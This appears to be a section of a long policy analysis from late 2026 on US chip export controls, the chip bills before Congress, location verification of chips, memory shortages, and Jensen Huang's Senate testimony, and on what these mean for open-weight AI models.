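The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the RTX 4090, because the card was powerful enough to be useful for AI. American stores kept selling the card to the public.

The newest control is the chip-rental rule, which took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

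The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single site or to several linked sites that work as one.

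DePue estimates that training DeepSeek's larger V4 model took at least six times the limit if the chips were B200s. One eight-chip server running K3 uses less than 5 percent of the limit. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model on rented chips, but a small Chinese company could still rent a server abroad to run a finished model.

The bureau's summary describes the rule as covering overseas data centers, but the detailed description refers to data centers "wherever located", which might seem to include American ones. However, the control applies only when someone exports chips, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them to a new user or use within a foreign country. A store in Ohio that sells a server to a hospital in Ohio does none of these things. Neither does a factory that ships chips from Taiwan to Texas. (The store could still break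 the law if it knew that the buyer planned to smuggle the server to China.)

The rule may affect some Americans indirectly. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that overseas data centers serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users. An American who rents from one of these data centers may therefore have to prove who they are. DeepSeek or Moonshot could also lose rented chips they use to serve American customers. But because these companies publish their weights, an American host with its own chips can offer the same models.

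The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster pointed out. The administration had already abandoned the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changed little in practice. But it would be strange for the first step of a crackdown on open-weight models to remove a control on weights.

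The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. This suggests that officials who wanted tougher chip controls had won an argument with Commerce about China's access to computing power.

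### The chip bills in Congress

By 4 December, three more controls were likely to pass Congress but were not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three chip bills to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, said it was the first time he had signaled his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. As of 4 December, negotiators were about to release the text of the defense package.

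The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it covers Chinese companies that use chips remotely in overseas data centers. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the advanced chips they ship abroad.

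The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Americans who use open-weight models don't buy this equipment, but the bill could still affect them because DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei's chips, and Huawei may make fewer of those chips if Chinese factories can't maintain their equipment.

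None of the three bills limits what Americans can buy or run at home. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which would apply only to exported chips. Scott also set the dispute over open weights aside in his opening statement, saying the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

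The plan to put these controls in the defense bill also predated the scandal. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported it on 17 July, more than three months before the first article about Alice Huang. Scott gave his support on the morning he questioned Jensen Huang, so the affair may have helped the bills overcome the last obstacle.

Two other bills deal with rented chips. The House has passed one from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the other, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect that a foreign adversary is misusing their service, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither had become law by early December. Both could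 affect data centers in the United States, since a customer in Shanghai can rent chips in Virginia. An American cloud company might have to check its customers more carefully or turn some away, but its American customers could still run K3.

### Location verification

The Chip Security Act comes closest to ZeroHedge's fear because it could lead manufacturers to build a monitoring function into chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It would give Commerce a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for any covered chip exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". That wording doesn't cover domestic sales, though the final text could differ.

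The mechanism doesn't have to be electronic. Commerce could choose from about four options, including inspections and location checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objected that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but not surprise visits, so a smuggler who knew the date could bring the chips back or hide the evidence. Rehman also thought the deadlines were too long for such a fast-changing technology.

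In the strictest option, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message over the internet, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A slow network can also make an honest owner's chip look farther away than it is, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip.

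Industry accounts differ on whether this is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his account from MIT Technology Review and noted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. By the end of November Nvidia was expanding its own export-control programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), so it may have less reason to resist.

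The bill requires a way to verify where exported chips are, which is much less than a power to turn off chips in American homes. There is a reasonable worry that the requirement could expand. Nvidia might put the same function in every chip, because making separate versions for American customers costs money, and a later Congress could then require American owners to turn it on. But a chip that runs an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection can't report its location, so to control it, the government would have to require chips that stop working when they can't report. Nvidia publicly opposed building such kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers would exploit them.

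### What it would take to restrict American buyers

Joe Biden came closest to regulating domestic AI hardware with an executive order in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any computing cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the numbers. Owners didn't need permission to build or use these clusters. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

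In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H200s could hold a model with one trillion weights at four bits, but not Kimi K3. A person with one gaming card would be well below the limit. None of the three chip bills includes such a limit. Warren told the December hearing that she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development, but she didn't propose limiting who can own a chip.

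If Congress wanted to license large servers, it would have some practical advantages, because few companies sell them, each one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they need a lot of power and cooling. The law would also be easier to defend in court than a license to publish weights, because buying a server is not itself speech. Developers could still challenge it under the First Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers, so the government can't always avoid the First Amendment by regulating equipment. A general rule for powerful chips would probably survive more easily than one aimed at people who run open models.

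Gaming cards would be much harder to control. Millions of Americans own one, and the chip that draws a game can also run a language model. Limiting the memory in each card would not help much, because free software can split a model between two smaller cards. To keep people from running models at home, the government would have to stop ordinary sales of the cards and deal with a huge secondhand market. That would be very damaging politically, and the models it blocked would be weaker than the ones people can use online.

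Trump can affect American buyers faster by taxing imports, since most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from Taiwan. In January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those meant for American data centers, start-ups and consumer products. Without the exemptions, the tariff would have made it more expensive for Americans to run any model, open or closed. The exemptions suggest that the White House wanted Americans to have more of this hardware.

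### Shortage and price

Large buyers can make hardware hard for others to get, even without a law. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of computer memory, with a target of 900,000 silicon wafers a month. Analysts put that at about 40 percent of world production, though the figure was a target and not a purchase. Two months later Micron, the third large manufacturer, said it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply bigger customers. Demand was still strong a year later. In early December 2026 the news site Paktechstan reported that Amazon was talking to Samsung and SK Hynix about memory for its next AI chip.

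Data-center chips use a fast kind of memory called HBM, and Micron has said that a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The 2.3 terabytes in a B300 server therefore take as much silicon as almost 7 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for more than 200 PCs with 32 gigabytes each. When manufacturers switch production to HBM, ordinary memory becomes more expensive for home users. Someone who already owns a suitable computer can keep using it, so a shortage mostly hurts people who want to start running models or need a bigger machine.

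Companies that run larger models face a similar problem with rents. Suppose a B300 rents for $4 an hour. Eight of them would cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 a month. If the big labs bid the price up to $8, a small company would have to pay another $23,000 a month. It could avoid some of this by paying a host per token, but Lambert found that the hosts weren't competing much on price during the shortage either.

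Chip controls might ease the shortage a little. If Chinese companies can no longer rent thousands of chips in Malaysia, the owners will have to find other customers, some of whom may run open-weight models. A ban on sales to China would free up less. Faisal reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. That is about 2 percent of its revenue.

In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. That could have helped start-ups and universities that were waiting behind larger buyers, although it would not have put them ahead of OpenAI. Nvidia lobbied against the bill and said it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. Congress left the bill out of that year's defense package. At the December hearing, Senator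 Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

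## What happened to open-weight AI after Huang returned

Jensen Huang defended open models to Congress twice within ten days of his return, in a private House interview on 1 December and before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Both times he was more guarded than in July. His return reversed the loss that Lambert and Sacks had feared, but the scandal continued. December was therefore a better test of whether the scandal would turn Congress against open weights than his eleven days away had been.

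### Huang's case for open models in December

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave the senators three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology; America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country; and open models are "important to America's freedom to innovate" because they help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. Two sentences of the three-page statement supported open models. Huang added that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply with it.

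Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in July Huang had called Chinese open models "excellent" and wanted Americans to embrace them. The December statement mentioned debates over China and open models but took no position on a ban. All three of its principles were compatible with banning Moonshot's Kimi while keeping Nvidia's Nemotron.

Huang also argued in the House interview that start-ups could build businesses on open models and that established companies could use them to reinvent themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*. He said Americans should be free to use both open and closed models, provided that the models had gone through rigorous evaluation, had appropriate safety protections, and complied with US law and national security requirements.

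Huang's conditions are easy to meet if developers can evaluate their own models. If he meant a government test, he was asking for more than the White House did in August, when it exempted American open models from its voluntary reviews. "Appropriate safety protections" is also an awkward standard for open weights, since users can train the protections away. A legislator drafting a licensing law could quote Huang to support it.

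The House has not released the transcript, so outsiders cannot check his exact wording. He also spent 11 hours that day answering questions about an alleged spy, which gave him good reason to sound agreeable. His caution may reflect his legal position more than his opinion of open models.

### What the senators asked about

The Senate hearing lasted more than three hours. CBS News listed its main subjects as chip diversion, the affair, the government's investigation of Megaspeed, Huang's security clearance and his talks with Trump about returning. Open models were not on the list. A senator could have asked about them in passing, but a proposal to restrict weights because of the scandal would probably have made the news. However, the hearing was officially about export controls, so a senator worried about open models had little reason to raise them there.

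Tim Scott, the chairman, came fairly close in his opening statement. He complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their AI work, according to the transcript in Hendrix. His complaint resembles the White House's accusation against Moonshot. But Scott's remedy was to keep advanced chips out of China, and he had just dismissed the debate over open and closed systems as esoteric.

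Elizabeth Warren's opening statement was more worrying for open-weight developers, although she didn't mention them. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) includes most of it. She called for limits on AI development, turned to chips, and then returned to regulation at the end. She said Huang might keep opposing rules that would cut into his profits, but his actions showed that "he cannot be trusted" and that Congress had to pass laws. She could give the same answer the next time he argues against restricting open models. ZeroHedge expected the scandal to work in roughly this way, though so far Warren has applied the argument to technology regulation in general.

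Most of the questioning was about smuggling. Huang told Scott that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies, and he said that chips leak out along the way.

In his written statement, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. This denial covers only what the company believed, so a seller that asked few questions could truthfully say the same.

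Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had sent chips to China. Huang replied that Nvidia's staff had visited the data centers, compared the equipment there with what the company had shipped, and found no evidence to support the claims. But he said Nvidia was learning about the affiliates from the press, "just as you are", and had reached no conclusion about the Blackwell chips that reporters had traced to China. The inspections therefore don't rule out diversion through the wider network or show whether companies tied to Alice Huang ever supplied DeepSeek, since Nvidia doesn't yet know which companies those are.

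Van Hollen also asked why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed while American companies were short of chips. Huang answered that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. This fits poorly with his second principle, that America should always come first. The sales are also relevant to Lambert's complaint that the start-ups hosting open models couldn't get enough hardware, because Nvidia under Huang was helping to pay for those models while selling scarce chips abroad.

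Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, suggested that a spy might influence a target as well as collect secrets. He pointed out that Jensen Huang had been lobbying for looser chip exports while he was seeing Alice Huang. Jensen Huang said nobody had suggested to him at the time that she had ties to Chinese intelligence. By his account, the affair ended in late 2025 or early 2026, at least several months before he defended Chinese open models in July, which would weaken any similar suspicion about his support for them.

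### Nvidia's new controls

Huang told the senators that Nvidia had created two posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. The chief security officer will now report directly to him. This gives security more senior representation in the company, but the officer will answer to the executive whose private life caused the alarm. Boggs (2026) reported in *Lawmakers raise new concerns ahead of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* that lawmakers left the House interview concerned about his electronic devices. The new board committee on national security and export controls may be a more independent check.

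Nvidia has also deployed tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that it helps verify the identity and location of chips after Nvidia's immediate customers have resold them. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers would be among the first to refuse it, but the software could still narrow a search by letting investigators spend less time on owners whose chips are where they should be.

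Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers who might have links to China's military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. If Congress responds by making cloud companies check who rents their chips, a start-up that hosts Kimi in Virginia will have more paperwork, but it can still host the model. Nothing Huang announced would limit what an American can download or run at home.

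### The pending deals and Nvidia's spending

*Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 16 November that Colette Kress was expected to rein in Nvidia's deals. *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026) said that start-ups and smaller cloud companies were already preparing for a slowdown, and that Nvidia had put $189 billion into AI that year. That figure probably includes commitments as well as cash, since Nvidia bought only $42.4 billion of equity in the six months to July. Kress gave up the top job a week later, too soon for either forecast to be properly tested.

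By 4 December there was no public sign that Huang's return had settled any of the four deals pending in November. The purchase of Hugging Face was never likely to close before 2027. The investments in Thinking Machines Lab and Groq and the partnership with Reflection AI had no announced outcome. Constantin had said in October that the Reflection talks were at an early stage, so two weeks without news don't suggest that they failed.

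Nvidia introduced its open model Nemotron 4 Super in early December. A model like that takes months to prepare, so the company's engineers must have done most of the work before Huang resigned. The release shows that nobody canceled the project while he was away, but it is only slight evidence about Nvidia's budget for the next model.

Nvidia can afford to fund another open model. On 1 December EconoTimes reported that Kress had reaffirmed a forecast of 75 percent revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. She also said that demand for AI infrastructure still exceeded supply. That shortage is bad for the start-ups that host open models, which were already struggling to get chips.

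Huang's return doesn't fully restore open-weight AI to its position in October. Every start-up that relies on Nvidia has seen its main supporter disappear overnight, so a sensible founder would now want a signed contract and a second investor, even if Huang is as generous as before.

### Huang's influence after the hearing

Huang still has the president's support. He told the senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

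A Justice Department official also told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. It isn't clear how hard the department had looked. When Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall."

For open models, access to the White House matters most in the short term, because officials can end the August exemption without a vote. Huang can presumably still call the president.

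Huang is much weaker in Congress. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, attributed his mistakes to arrogance. A House committee summary found that Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, appeared to contradict each other on several issues (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*).

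None of this weakens his arguments for open models. Hugging Face did use an open model to contain an intrusion, regardless of who cites the example. But legislators can't easily check much of what a company tells them, such as how well its safeguards work or how much a rule would cost. They have to decide whether to trust the person telling them, and several senators have said publicly that they don't trust Huang.

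By December, Huang's closeness to Trump had become a liability in the Senate too. Senators were treating it as part of the scandal, although in July his access to the president had made him unusually useful to open-weight developers. Van Hollen accused him and Trump of a "cozy, back scratching relationship" that had compromised national security. Huang denied paying $1 million for dinner at Mar-a-Lago, though he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

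Huang may also have less time and goodwill to devote to open models. Scott urged him to be "full throated" in supporting the export-control bills that committee members wanted to pass. Nvidia had lobbied hard against similar measures the year before. If Huang has to bargain with Congress, he will probably put chip sales first, since two of his three principles were about chips.

The inquiries will continue into 2027. Gallego warned Huang that a change of leadership in Congress would soon bring "a lot more subpoena power". The sponsors of this year's AI bills can reintroduce them at about the same time, so Huang could be answering subpoenas when open-weight developers need someone to argue about the details of a licensing law. Microsoft or Hugging Face might be better suited to that.

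Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify at the next hearing, on 17 December. The committee authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't attend, after he appeared to waver, though he wrote on X that he would be there. His testimony could matter more for open weights than Huang's did, because his department oversees chip exports and would enforce most of the proposed rules on AI models.

### What eleven days can test

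Only six full working days passed between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement. Congress almost never passes a law that fast. The 2024 law against TikTok moved unusually quickly, but took seven weeks from introduction to the president's signature. The plan to put chip controls in this year's defense bill was in the news by 17 July, and the controls still weren't law 20 weeks later.

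If Huang's departure had created a 50 percent chance that Congress would restrict open weights within a year, with the risk spread evenly over that time, the chance of a law in the first eleven days would have been about 2 percent. Both those who believed in a coming crackdown and those who doubted it should therefore have expected no law by 23 November, so the absence of one is almost no evidence for either view.

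The executive branch can act much faster. In June, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models with a single letter, and in November it issued the chip-rental rule four days after Huang's resignation. Officials had time while Huang was gone to end the exemption for open models or warn companies against Kimi, but there is no public sign that they did either. This is weak evidence that he wasn't the only thing holding them back, though they may have expected him to return.

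ZeroHedge, Sacks and Lambert are not known to have retracted their claims, and Huang's return doesn't oblige them to. Lambert's forecast and the Financial Times report that Slashdot quoted described what would happen without Huang, so once he came back, nobody could find out whether they had been right. Lambert could even say that the episode proved his point, since American open-model developers had depended on one man keeping his job.

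ZeroHedge has less excuse for not revisiting its prediction, because part of it can still be tested while Huang runs Nvidia. If a senator cites Alice Huang in 2027 to win votes for a ban on DeepSeek's models, ZeroHedge will have been partly right.
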